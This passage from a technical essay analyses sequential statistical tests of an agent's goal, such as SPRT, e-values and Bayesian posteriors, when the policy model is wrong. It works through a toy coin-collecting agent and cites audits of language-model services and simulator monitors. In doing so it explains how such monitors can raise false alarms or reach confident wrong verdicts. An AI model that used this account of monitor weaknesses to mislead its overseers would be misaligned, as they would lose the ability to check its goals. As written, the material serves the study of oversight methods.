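A Bayesian observer gives each goal a prior probability and updates it after every choice. This observer can be misled in the same way as a test with a threshold, because the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the observer starts out 99% sure that the very clumsy agent wants coins. After 60 coins and 40 exits, the likelihood ratio is 10^10 against coin collecting, and the observer's probability for that goal falls to about one in a hundred million.

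Robert Berk described the general pattern in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). When the model is correct, the posterior concentrates on the true value of the unknown parameter. Berk showed that when the model is incorrect, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart explicitly describe the posterior as concentrating near the distributions in the prior's support that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence from the truth also determines the sign of the drift.

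For the very clumsy agent, the asymptotic carrier contains only the model for B. As long as both goals start with nonzero probability, their prior probabilities affect how long the posterior takes to converge to that model, but not which model it converges to. Changing the list of models, however, can change the carrier. If the observer allowed several values of β for an agent that wants coins, one of them could match a coin probability of 0.6, and the nearest model would then belong to the right goal. This works only if the list includes the agent's actual kind of error.

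Berk's set may also contain more than one point, and he gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over it. The same happens in the coin test if the agent takes exactly 68.8% of the coins. Both models are then equally far from its behavior, so the log evidence has zero drift and wanders without limit in both directions. An observer who watches forever will at some times be almost certain that the agent wants coins and at other times that it wants the exit.

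### Mild misfit and Wald's root

The mildly clumsy agent lies on the safe side of the changeover. The evidence against A falls on average, so a long record of its behavior will almost always favor the right goal. But the observer stops at the first crossing of the threshold, and a few early exits may get there before the drift takes effect. (The drift is negative only because the model for B fits this agent badly, and a test that learns its alternative from the agent's choices removes that protection.)

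Ville's inequality does not limit the risk to 5% here, because the likelihood ratio no longer has mean one under the agent's real behavior. A power of the ratio does, however. Wald's root is the positive number h for which

E_Q[(p_B(x)/p_A(x))^h] = 1.

For the mildly clumsy agent, the equation is

0.8 × (4/9)^h + 0.2 × 6^h = 1,

and its solution is h = 0.44, where the two terms are 0.56 and 0.44.

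The average on the left equals one at h = 0, because every term in it is one. Its slope there is the drift, which is negative, so the average first falls below one as h increases. But each exit contributes a factor of 6^h, which grows without limit, so the average eventually rises back above one. Because the curve is convex, it crosses one at exactly one positive h, which is the root. If the agent fits the model for A, the root is h = 1, which is the mean-one property behind Ville's inequality. If the drift is positive, the second crossing is at a negative h, so there is no positive root.

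The ratio raised to the power h starts at 1, and each new choice multiplies it by a factor with mean one. This is what Ville's inequality needs. The original ratio reaches 20 exactly when its power reaches 20^0.44 = 3.74, so the chance of ever rejecting A is at most

1/3.74 = 27%.

The MIT chapter derives this bound for a test with two thresholds, but the bound also holds with no lower threshold (*Martingales, plain, sub, and super*, lecture slides, 2011).

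The true chance is smaller because of overshoot, and a recent result shows by how much. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn Ville's inequality into an equation. For a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and never rises on average, let b be the threshold and p the chance of crossing it. Then

1 = b × p + V + D + R.

V is the expected overshoot, counting runs that never cross as zero. D is the expected decrease before crossing, and R is the expected value left over in runs that never cross. For the power of the likelihood ratio, D is zero because each factor has mean exactly one. R is zero because the negative drift sends the ratio to zero in every run that does not cross. What remains is

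p = 1/(b + average overshoot),

where the average covers only the runs that cross.

Just before the crossing, the ratio is below 20, and an exit multiplies it by 6, so it crosses to a value between 20 and 120. Raised to the power 0.44, that value is between 3.74 and 8.2, so the chance of rejection is between 1/8.2 and 1/3.74, or between 12% and 27%. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to a rejection gives the exact chance, which is about 19%.

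The same calculation works for other degrees of clumsiness.

| Actual probability of taking the coin | Drift per level | Root h | Chance of ever rejecting A at a threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.55 | 1 | 1–5% |
| 0.85 | −0.42 | 0.69 | 4–13% |
| 0.80 | −0.29 | 0.44 | 12–27% |
| 0.75 | −0.16 | 0.23 | 33–50% |
| 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 82–88% |
| 0.688 or less | zero or positive | none | 100% |

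The risk of a wrong rejection rises steeply long before the drift changes sign. Misfit can also lower the risk. For an agent that takes 95% of the coins, h is about 1.48, and the chance of a wrong rejection is at most 1.2%. A nominal rate of 5% therefore understates the risk for agents clumsier than the model and overstates it for more reliable ones.

A higher threshold helps here, unlike when the drift is reversed, but it lengthens the test more than the nominal rates suggest. To guarantee a 5% error rate for the mildly clumsy agent, the observer needs a threshold of 20^(1/h), which is about 900. By the drift calculation, the test would then need about nine levels to reject, instead of four, when the agent really follows the model for B. For the agent with a coin probability of 0.7, the required threshold is about 10^31. An observer who could calculate h would already know the agent's real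 coin probability, so correcting the policy model would be the better repair.

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas find similar sensitivity in likelihood-ratio tests with a fixed number of observations. They measure how fast the error probability shrinks as the number of observations grows. If the real distribution lies within a small KL divergence r of the assumed one, the worst-case rate falls by an amount proportional to √r. Because of the square root, a small divergence lowers the worst-case rate more per unit of divergence than a larger one does. In the coin test, similarly, a coin probability of 0.85 has a KL divergence of 0.012 from the model for A and lowers h by 0.31, while a divergence almost four times as large lowers h by only 0.56.

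In the worst case, an adversary who can alter the recorded observations by a small amount does no more damage than an equally large error in the assumed distributions. Observers who protect their records from manipulation should therefore worry at least as much about the policy model they use to interpret those records.

Overshoot provides an accidental safety margin, and removing it leaves a test less room for a policy model that is slightly wrong. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) modifies Wald's test to remove overshoot, and De la Peña and colleagues use their identity to find lower thresholds that still respect the nominal error rate. In the coin test, lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 is safe if the model for A is correct, since the chance of a wrong rejection rises only from 2.3% to 4%. For the mildly clumsy agent, however,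 that chance rises from 19% to about 23%.

### Equal misfit: a coin toss reported at 5% error

The behavior of an agent that takes 68.8% of the coins favors neither goal. With thresholds of 20 and 0.05, Wald's test still stops after only about nine levels on average, rejecting A in 46% of runs and accepting it in the rest. The observer reports either verdict with a nominal error rate of 5%.

Random fluctuations produce the verdict because they do not cancel out when summed. Even when the drift is zero, the log-likelihood ratio after n choices typically lies about √n step sizes from zero. The total therefore becomes large even though the average evidence per choice shrinks toward zero.

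*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) examines Bayesian model comparison when every model is wrong. In its simplest example, a fair coin produces the data, and the observer compares a model with a 40% chance of heads to one with a 60% chance, giving each a starting probability of one half. The two models are equally wrong, and no number of tosses favors either on average, so a sensible observer would stay undecided. But the likelihood ratio depends on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, and each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% model by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, a typical difference of 32 in either direction gives odds of several hundred thousand to one for one of the models.

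| Tosses | Share of datasets in which neither model reaches 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

As data accumulate, the posterior almost always puts nearly all its probability on one of the two models, favoring each half the time. Yang and Zhu find the same behavior whenever two models are equally wrong but make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values. Free parameters do not prevent it, so even if the observer estimated a separate β for each goal, two equally poor best fits could still lead to a confident verdict.

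Exact equality would be rare, but near equality can also make the method "overconfident before it becomes reliable", as Yang and Zhu put it. They replace the 40% model with a 42% model, which is slightly nearer to the fair coin than the 60% model is. With enough tosses, the posterior will favor the 42% model. After 1,000 tosses, however, the 60% model still has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. Support this strong for the worse model occurs in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

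Those figures assume that the observer looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Stopping at the first convincing result makes the problem much worse. Wald's root for this comparison is 0.11, so if the observer checks after every toss and stops as soon as the probability of the 60% model passes 99%, the chance of eventually stopping is 57–60%. If the 42% model were exactly right, that chance would be at most about 1%, by Ville's inequality.

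Yang and Zhu note that strong support for the worse model arises when the two models err in opposite directions. If both err in the same direction, such as 40% and 42% for a fair coin, the nearer one dominates. The clumsy coin collectors fall into the first case, since their coin probabilities lie between those of the two models. This case is probably common in goal tests, because mistakes and habits dilute the behavior a goal would produce and so tend to move an agent's behavior toward the range between the two models' predictions.

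The problem also appears in Bayesian estimation of evolutionary trees, Yang and Zhu's main concern, where biologists often obtain posterior probabilities near 100% for conflicting trees. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 sites in the genetic sequences. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) also shows that a posterior can assign nearly all the probability to one model, and then just as much to another on a slightly different dataset. Repeating a goal test on fresh choices can therefore reveal equal misfit, because the verdicts will differ. It does not reveal a strongly reversed drift, because the repeated tests will mostly agree on the wrong goal.

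### Slow tests that give no warning

Misfit can also remove the speed advantage of sequential tests. *Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) compares the SPRT with a fixed-sample test that has similar error probabilities. Both tests decide whether a coin lands heads 80% or 20% of the time. On average, the SPRT needs only about a third as many tosses as the fixed-sample test if one of these hypotheses is correct, but about four more if the coin is fair. In about 5% of cases with a fair coin, it needs more than 65 tosses. It also accepts each hypothesis half the time, so its verdict carries no information. The fixed-sample test is equally uninformative for a fair coin, but its number of tosses is set in advance.

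This seems to conflict with Ramdas and Wang's simulation, in which the SPRT stayed faster than the fixed-sample test even for a coin midway between the two hypotheses, but the error rates explain the difference. With zero drift, the SPRT's average stopping time equals the average squared log evidence at stopping divided by the variance of one step, so it grows with the square of the log threshold. The number of samples a fixed-sample test needs grows only roughly in proportion to the log threshold. Under this misfit, the SPRT therefore becomes slower when the error rates are strict enough, though it is still faster at 5% error.

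Fauß and Poor argue that how an SPRT ends gives an observer no reliable sign of model misfit. In a fixed-sample test, the observer can judge how much to trust the decision by how far the final statistic is from the threshold. The SPRT always stops close to one of its thresholds, so this information is lost. That leaves only the number of observations, which they consider much less informative than a p-value.

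In the coin test, that signal is weak. The observer reaches a verdict after five or six levels on average when the agent fits one of the two models, and after about nine when the agent has zero drift. Individual tests vary by more than this difference, so a verdict at the ninth level is little evidence of whether the models fit. The observer can also wrongly reject A early, because the very clumsy agent heads for the exit in both of its first two levels 16% of the time, and the observer then rejects A immediately.

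Fauß and Poor describe a simple remedy that Wald had already proposed: stop after a maximum number of observations, even if the evidence has not reached a threshold. They call this an excellent choice in practice because it prevents very long delays. It does less to prevent wrong rejections. If the observer of the very clumsy agent stops after 20 levels, the one-sided test will already have rejected the right goal in 76% of runs.

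## What happens to e-values when the null model is wrong

A test loses its error guarantee when its model of the null goal is wrong, whereas a wrong model of the rival goal only reduces its power. Once the guarantee is lost, the rival determines how likely the test is to reject the agent's true goal. For example, the test usually does not reject the goal of the mildly clumsy agent, which gets 80% of the coins, if the rival is fixed. But if the rival learns from the agent's choices, the test is certain to reject that goal eventually.

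### A wrong model of the rival

Polson and colleagues simulated a test of a null hypothesis that a coin was fair against the alternative that it landed heads 80% of the time. The coin they tossed landed heads 55% of the time, so the null was false, but none of 500 runs reached the rejection threshold within 300 tosses. The null described the data much better than the alternative did, so the log evidence against the null fell by 0.154 per toss on average.

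The simulation was short for such a small departure from the null. Even a rival with the correct rate of 55% would need about 600 tosses on average to reach a threshold of 20. The test would eventually reject the null with that rival if the tosses continued, whereas with the 80% rival the average evidence against the null keeps falling.

In a goal test, failing to reject coin collecting is therefore weak evidence for it. The agent may have a different goal that the observer has modeled badly, like the exit seeker that picks up 75% of the coins because they lie on its way to the exit.

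### A wrong model of the null

An experiment in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) shows how far the error rate can exceed its guaranteed limit when the null model understates the variance. The null was a regression model that predicted a normal distribution for each new value. When the data followed the predictions exactly, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected the model in 3.2% of runs. When the data had the predicted means but twice the predicted variance, the rejection rate rose to 36.45%, and at four times the variance it reached 90.65%. Using the wrong alternative model only reduced the test's power.

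The cause is the loss of the mean-one property. In the coin test, with factors of 4/9 for a coin and 6 for an exit, an agent that takes the coin with probability q has a mean factor of

q × 4/9 + (1 − q) × 6 = 6 − 5.56q.

At q = 0.9 this equals one. For the mildly clumsy agent it is 1.56, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

Whether the 5% limit holds when the policy model is wrong depends on the direction of the error. If the agent takes more than 90% of the coins, the mean factor is below one and the limit still holds. The regression test was likewise conservative when the data varied less than the model predicted. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) finds more generally that which false nulls preserve the original error limit depends on the rival model. Here the model for B predicts fewer coins than the model for A, so the limit holds for agents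 that take too many coins. If the rival predicted more coins, the limit would instead hold for agents that take too few.

The robustness that some papers attribute to e-values does not protect against a wrong null model. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) credits them with "more robustness" to experimental decisions that depend on the data, such as choosing the error rate after seeing the results. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) calls them robust for repeated or cumulative experiments. With e-values, an observer can stop whenever the evidence looks convincing, or continue a test that someone else abandoned. But both papers derive these advantages from the requirement that the e-value has mean at most one under the null, and this requirement fails when the null's policy model is wrong.

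Even universal inference, an e-value method flexible enough to test large families of distributions, assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) reports that if it does not, valid conclusions about the member closest to the true distribution require either strong extra conditions or changes to the method.

### A bound for approximate e-processes

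If the mean factor exceeds one by a known amount, part of the guarantee can be saved. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, define an approximate e-process. At choice n, its mean factor may be as large as 1 + ε_n, and even this limit may fail with probability δ_n. They prove that the chance of reaching 1/α within N choices is at most

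α × (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂)…(1 + ε_N) + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N.

If the limit on the mean factor always holds, dividing the running evidence by the product of the (1 + ε_n) terms gives a quantity that does not rise on average, so Ville's inequality applies to it. The division also lowers the threshold by the same product, so the product multiplies α. The δ terms add the chance that the limit fails at some point.

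Suppose the observer knows that the agent takes at least 89% of the coins on ordinary levels, but that one level in a thousand is so unusual that anything might happen. Then ε is 0.056 and δ is 0.001. Over 20 levels, the product raises the 5% limit to 14.7%, and the unusual levels add two percentage points. After 56 levels the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information, even though the policy model was wrong by only one percentage point on ordinary levels.

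For the mildly clumsy agent, ε is 0.56, so the bound is 71% after six levels and more than 100% after seven. The actual risk, found by adding up the probabilities of the paths that lead to a rejection, is only 8.6% within seven levels and about 19% if the test runs forever. The bound is loose because it uses only the mean factor, so it must hold for every process with that mean, including ones with a much higher risk.

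The bound is more useful when the null model improves during the test. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues test whether one feature, such as a mutation in HIV, helps to predict an outcome once the other features are known. Their null includes the distribution of that feature given the others, which they have to estimate. Their ε_n is proportional to the error in this estimate multiplied by the degree to which the prediction model still relies on the irrelevant feature, and both shrink as data arrive.

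In a linear example with normally distributed data, ε_n falls in proportion to 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is about 1.64, so the total inflation stays limited however long the test runs. Earlier bounds counted only the error in the estimated distribution, which falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the sum of those errors grows without limit. On real HIV data, none of the e-processes rejected the null for a mutation thought to have no effect. This is encouraging, but it covers only one mutation in one dataset.

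A goal test with a fixed policy model does not improve in this way, because ε is the same at the thousandth level as at the first. The observer could update the model for A from the agent's choices, but the model would then eventually fit an exit seeker as well as a coin collector.

### Why the mean can rise while the typical path falls

The mildly clumsy agent can have both a mean factor of 1.56 and a negative drift because the mean of the likelihood ratio against A is far above its typical value. After 20 levels, the mean is about 6,900, but the ratio in a typical run, with 16 coins and 4 exits, is 0.003.

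Both numbers are correct, because a few very rare runs dominate the mean. About 70% of it comes from runs with at least 15 exits in 20 levels, which happen about once in 5.5 million runs and have ratios above eight billion. The average of a few thousand simulated runs would probably be far below 6,900.

The typical path depends instead on the mean of the factor's logarithm. For this agent, that mean is −0.29 per level, equivalent to multiplying the ratio by 0.75. The logarithm of the mean factor is +0.44. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the mean, and the gap is wide here because the two possible factors, 4/9 and 6, are far apart.

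When the mean factor is above one, the error guarantee no longer holds, but a wrong rejection is not necessarily likely. Wald's root gives a better estimate of that risk.

### Fixed and learned rivals

The mildly clumsy agent is protected because rival B fits poorly. But a poorly fitting rival can also leave a test without power, so observers have good reason to replace it. Polson and colleagues recommend averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible rivals. The observer can also fit the rival to the agent's past choices.

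After the agent has taken k coins in m levels, a simple learned rival predicts that it will take the next coin with probability (k + 1)/(m + 2). Averaging the likelihood ratio over all coin rates from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives the same test. If the null's policy model is right, each factor still has mean one, because the observer fixes the prediction before seeing the next choice.

The rival model must be fitted before each new observation is seen. Polson and colleagues also simulated a ratio whose rival was the best fit to all the data so far, including the latest observation. With a threshold of 20 and up to 500 observations, this ratio rejected a true null in 22.5% of runs, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary likelihood ratio.

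As the learned rival comes to match the agent's real behavior Q, its own KL divergence from Q shrinks to zero. The log evidence against A then grows at the rate

D(Q‖A),

which is positive whenever the agent differs from the model for A at all. For the mildly clumsy agent, the rate is 0.044 per level, so the evidence would reach 20 after about 67 levels if the rival were perfect from the start. Learning slows this down. Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, gives the classical cost for a model with d adjustable parameters as about (d/2) ln n after n observations. With one parameter, the expected time to rejection rises to roughly 120 levels. A more flexible rival costs more, but a logarithm eventually loses to steady growth, so the cost only postpones the rejection.

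The table compares the two rivals. Its last two columns leave out the cost of learning.

| Actual probability of taking the coin | Mean factor, rival B | Log evidence per level, rival B | Log evidence per level, learned rival | Levels to reach 20, learned rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.017 | 179 |
| 0.90 | 1 | −0.55 | 0 | no steady growth |
| 0.88 | 1.11 | −0.50 | 0.002 | 1,425 |
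| 0.80 | 1.56 | −0.29 | 0.044 | 67 |
| 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 10 |

The oddest result is in the first row, where the learned test eventually rejects coin collecting because the agent, which takes 95% of the coins, is better at collecting them than the policy model expects. The observer can prevent this by allowing only rivals with a coin rate below 0.9, since every such rival has a mean factor of at most one for this agent. This restriction does not help with the clumsy agents.

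The table also shows that the mean factor is a poor guide to the risk of false rejection. For the mildly clumsy agent, a rival that matches its behavior has a mean factor of 1.11, much closer to one than rival B's 1.56. Yet only the test with the matching rival is certain to reject, because that rival's gains are steady while rival B's come in rare bursts.

The same problem arises in experiments on websites and medicines. Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, points out that a test which averages over all nonzero effects will reject the null for an effect too small to matter, such as a 0.1% increase in clicks on an advertisement. Shim therefore replaces the null of no effect with an interval of negligible effects, and the new test divides by an average over that interval. Polson and colleagues explain that a ratio of this kind has mean one under the average over the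 interval, but a guarantee for every effect inside the interval requires a further construction.

Whether such sensitivity is a fault depends on what the observer wants to know. Bortolato audited an online service to check whether its replies came from the language model it advertised. The auditor asked for random colors, numbers and coin flips, and compared the answers with replies from a local copy of the model. In one scenario, the service gave the advertised model's most frequent replies more often, as happens when the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, is lowered. The share of the most common color rose from 23% to 44%.

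One test used a compressed version of the advertised model as its rival, as a guess at the substitute, and it never rejected. Three tests that learned their rivals during the audit rejected in every run, after a median of 78 to 130 queries. Those rejections are correct if the auditor wants to know whether the replies follow the advertised distribution, but they are false alarms if the auditor wants to know whether the advertised model is answering, since changing the temperature doesn't change the model. The clumsy coin collectors are a closely similar case, because they pursue the same goal as the model for A and differ from it only in the sharpness β.

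### Error in a single test and in a sequence

Bortolato contrasts this steady accumulation with the much smaller effect on tests that look at the data once. In a simulation test, the observer computes a statistic for the real data and for several simulated datasets, and rejects the null if the real value is unusually large among them. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, prove that if the simulated datasets always come from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the correct one, the error rate is at most α + ε, regardless of the number of simulated datasets. If the distance is small only on average, the bound becomes α + √(2ε).

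So with ε = 0.01, a single 5% test has an error rate of at most 6%. In a sequential test, the error enters the evidence again at every step. As Bortolato notes, the expected factor and the growth of the evidence depend on two other measures of distance, related to total variation distance by

2 × TV² ≤ KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative error of the null model's probabilities. The mean factor is 1 + χ² when the rival matches the real behavior. For the mildly clumsy agent, the three terms are 0.02, 0.044 and 0.105. The left-hand inequality means that any difference in total variation, however small, makes the KL divergence positive, so evidence for a well-chosen rival can accumulate forever.

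The KL divergence can also be large when the total variation distance is small, if the agent sometimes does things to which the null model gives almost no probability. Suppose the model for A gives the coin a probability of 0.999, and the agent takes 98% of the coins. The total variation distance is only 0.019, about a fifth of the mildly clumsy agent's, but the KL divergence is 0.041, nearly the same as that agent's. A test with a learned rival would therefore reject this very reliable agent's goal almost as quickly as the clumsy agent's. Policy models close to perfect optimality are vulnerable to this problem because they give mistakes so little probability.

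Testing only once does not protect an observer who needs many choices. If the single test uses a record of 100 levels, ε is the distance between the distributions of whole records, not of single choices. For the mildly clumsy agent and the model for A, that distance is 0.85, so the limit is 90%. The single test's loss stays small only if the distribution of the entire record is close to the one the null predicts.

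The same reasoning gives a useful limit for sequential tests that stop after at most n choices. Whether such a test rejects depends only on the first n choices, so misfit can raise the error rate by no more than the total variation distance between records of that length. KL divergence adds up over independent choices, so by the inequality above, the error rate is at most

α + √(n × D(Q‖A)/2).

This holds for any rival, fixed or learned. For an agent that takes 89% of the coins, the limit is about 12% for a 20-level test and 21% for a 100-level test. For the mildly clumsy agent, it is already 72% at 20 levels. Capping the number of choices therefore helps when the misfit is slight but does little when it is moderate.

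Bortolato gives a related rule of thumb for when to expect false alarms. If the null model has a persistent error with KL divergence δ per step, the evidence in any test of this kind grows by at most δ per step on average, so false alarms should not become common much before ln(1/α)/δ steps. For the agent that takes 89% of the coins, that is about 5,500 levels. A monitor that runs permanently will eventually pass that point.

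### False alarms in a simulated insulin trial

Bortolato measured the effect of accumulated error in a simulated trial comparing five automatic insulin-dosing strategies for type 1 diabetes. The monitor tested whether a computer model, or digital twin, correctly predicted each participant's blood glucose. Because the participants were simulated, the twin's model of the body was exactly right in the runs that measured false alarms.

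The trial had three stages. Fifty new participants joined at each stage, and everyone already enrolled stayed for another day, giving a total of 150 participants and 300 participant-days. After each of the first two stages, the trial dropped strategies that were doing badly and moved their participants to the best remaining one. Each participant's physical state carried over from one day to the next.

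For each participant-day, the monitor ran the twin 16 times, then scored the real glucose record and each simulated one using a classifier that learned during the trial to tell real records from simulated ones. The e-value was 17 times the real record's share of the total score. If the twin is right, the real record is equivalent to a 17th draw from it, so its average share is 1/17 and the e-value has mean one, whatever the classifier has learned.

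The monitor raised a false alarm in 2% of trials when it started the twin from each participant's current state under the assigned strategy. Bortolato then repeated the experiment with a twin that used the same physiology and the correct strategy but started every day from rest, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 95% of trials. After the first day, participants no longer started from rest, and those who had switched strategies were still affected by the earlier treatment. The classifier learned these differences, and the monitor counted them as evidence against the twin.

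When Bortolato made all participants 25% less sensitive to insulin, the valid monitor detected the change after a median of four participant-days, despite its low error rate. But the monitor had access to the participants' exact physical state, which a real trial would have to estimate from glucose and insulin records. An error in that estimate would recur every day, and Bortolato leaves open how to extend the guarantees for a single approximate test to a sequence of such tests.

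## Correlated choices and adaptively chosen queries

A sequential goal test multiplies together one factor per choice, so its error guarantee requires the policy model to give the right probability for each choice given everything that came before. A model that is right only on average doesn't meet this requirement. For example, an agent whose choices come in runs can take exactly 90% of the coins, as the model for A predicts, and still face a 22% risk of wrong rejection. The observer can safely pick each level based on earlier results if the policy model is right for every kind of level. If the model is wrong for some kinds, an observer who looks for informative levels may keep picking the kinds it gets wrong.

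### Choices that come in runs

Suppose an agent that wants coins makes a new decision only at every fifth level and repeats it at the next four. Each time it decides, it chooses the coin with probability 0.9. It then has a 0.9 chance of taking the coin at every level, and it takes 90% of the coins in the long run. The observer assumes the choices are independent and multiplies the usual factors, 4/9 for a coin and 6 for an exit.

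- **Levels 1–5.** With probability 0.1 the agent decides on the exit. The ratio goes to 6 and then 36, and the observer rejects A at the second level. Otherwise the agent takes five coins, and the ratio falls to (4/9)⁵ = 0.017.
- **Levels 6–10.** After five coins, the agent again decides on the exit with probability 0.1. The ratio climbs from 0.017 to 0.10, 0.62, 3.7 and 22.5, and the observer rejects A at the ninth level.

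The risk of wrong rejection within these two blocks is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, almost four times the nominal 5%. Later blocks raise it to about 22%.

Each factor still has mean one individually. But if the agent heads for the exit at the start of a block, the next four factors are certain to be 6, so the mean of the whole ratio is 3.8 after two levels and 778 after five. The drift can't be used to detect this correlation, because it is −0.55 per level, the same as for an agent with independent choices.

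Dependence can also make a test safer. An agent that heads for the exit at every tenth level also takes 90% of the coins, but the observer never rejects its goal, because each exit multiplies the ratio by 6 and the nine coins that follow divide it by almost 1,500.

One repair is to use only every fifth level. The remaining choices are independent, and the risk falls back to 2.3%. Raising the likelihood ratio to the power 1/5 has the same effect, because five equal factors, each raised to that power, multiply to a single factor with mean one. Both repairs need about five times as many levels and require the observer to know how long the runs last. If the runs last ten levels and the observer uses every fifth, the risk is still above 10%.

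A policy model that includes the agent's history could give the coin a probability of 0.9 at a fresh decision and 0.98 right after another coin in the same block. The false alarms in Bortolato's insulin trial occurred because the digital twin left out this kind of history, namely what had happened to participants on earlier days. But a model that includes history has more parameters that can be wrong, and an error in any of them recurs throughout the test.

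### Agents that learn or change

An agent that improves during the test can also match the model on average and still be rejected. Suppose it takes 60% of the coins in its first ten levels, while it learns the controls, and 93.3% in the next 90, for an average of 90 coins in 100 levels. In 56% of runs, the observer rejects its goal within the first ten levels, before it improves. Practice levels before the test would help if the agent finished learning during them. An agent whose errors depended on the evidence so far would be harder to handle, and robust tests have to allow for such agents.

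A change of goal causes the opposite problem. If an agent fits the model for A for 100 levels and then switches to the model for B, the log evidence against A is about −55 at the switch. It then rises by 0.75 per level, so it takes roughly another 77 levels to reach the threshold.

The observer can shorten this delay by dividing the initial stake equally among 200 tests, each starting at a different level. A test that starts near the switch then has to reach 4,000 instead of 20, which takes about 11 levels. The combined evidence has mean one under the null, so the error guarantee still holds. Zhou and colleagues similarly add changepoint detection to the likelihood-ratio tests in their audits of AI systems.

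### Adaptive queries when the model is right

An observer who can choose the levels will want those that separate the goals best. Call each such choice a query. If the policy model for A gives the right probabilities for every query, given the past, the observer may use any rule to pick the next one. The earlier one-line proof still works because, once the observer has fixed the query, the next factor has mean one given the past. Bortolato proves the corresponding result for tests of a simulator, where the guarantee holds for every rule, including rules that depend on the test's accumulated evidence. The null then covers only the queries asked, so the test cannot detect misfit on queries that the rule never chooses.

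The condition about the past is easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues assume that an AI system's scores are independent once the query is known. This is plausible if each question goes to a fresh copy of the system, but it may fail if the system can see its earlier answers and repeats them, like the agent that decides only at every fifth level.

Adaptive queries can save a lot of effort. In Bortolato's audit of an online language-model service, the auditor scored each prompt by the average log growth of past bets on it, plus a bonus if it had rarely been used, and chose the prompt with the highest score for each query. Every prompt got at least a tenth of the queries.

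All five scoring methods in the audit needed fewer queries with this rule than with random prompts in every scenario where they detected a substitution. The reductions ranged from 8% to 61%. The auditor learned to ask for colors more often because the substitute models differed most from the advertised one on those prompts. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs, which is consistent with the nominal 5% given the number of simulations.

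### Ignoring which query was asked

The guarantee fails if the observer predicts each choice without regard to the query. Suppose an agent with goal A takes the coin with probability 0.9 on jump levels, where the coin lies across a gap, and 0.7 on corridor levels, where it lies down a side passage. The observer expects an equal mix of levels and uses the average, 0.8, for every level. If the query rule comes to select only corridor levels, a rival that has learned the agent's behavior gains evidence of 0.028 per level. The test then rejects the right goal after about 106 levels, even though the agent fits the model for both kinds of level.

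Bortolato's Proposition 2 makes this general. Let P be the distribution of real outcomes under the chosen query, and let R be a reference distribution that ignores the query. The null is true, so a simulator run under the right query would reproduce P. If the monitor compares the real outcomes with draws from R instead, then, as the number of draws grows, the mean factor for the likelihood-ratio bet approaches

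1 + χ²(P‖R).

In the example this is 1.0625. The mean factor equals one for every bet only if P and R are the same. The monitor's evidence will grow exponentially if the rule settles on one query and the monitor settles on a bet with a mean factor above one, makes enough draws, and stakes a small enough share of its evidence on each bet. The monitor is then certain to reject a true null. The exponential growth rate is at most KL(P‖R) per step, which is at most ln K when R is an equal mixture over K queries.

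Bortolato tested this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which pays best. The simulator reproduced all three options perfectly. The monitor raised a false alarm in 2.8% of runs when it simulated the option the algorithm had chosen, and in every run when it simulated options at random. In the language-model audit, comparing the service's replies with the local model's replies to a random prompt, instead of the same prompt, also produced a false alarm in every run.

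### Informative queries that seek out misfit

Recording the query does not help if the policy model is wrong for that query. Suppose an agent with goal B takes the coin with probability 0.4 on both kinds of level, and the very clumsy agent is clumsy only at jumping.

| | Jump levels | Corridor levels |
|---|---|---|
| Coin probability, model for A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Coin probability, model for B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
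| Very clumsy agent's actual coin probability | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Predicted growth against A if the agent fits B | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Predicted growth against B if the agent fits A | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Actual drift against A for the very clumsy agent | +0.23 | −0.18 |

An observer who maximizes predicted discrimination always chooses jump levels, where the evidence drifts toward the wrong goal. Corridor levels would have led to the right goal. A rule based on past gains, like the one in Bortolato's audit, would lead to the same mistake, because evidence against A accumulates only on jump levels.

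No rule that uses only the two policy models can avoid this. Randomly changing 24% of the coin outcomes on jump levels to exits, and 16% of the exit outcomes to coins, would exactly reproduce both models' predictions for corridor levels. Under both models, corridor levels are therefore a noisier version of jump levels. To prefer corridor levels, the observer needs outside information, such as how agents with known goals behave on each kind of level.

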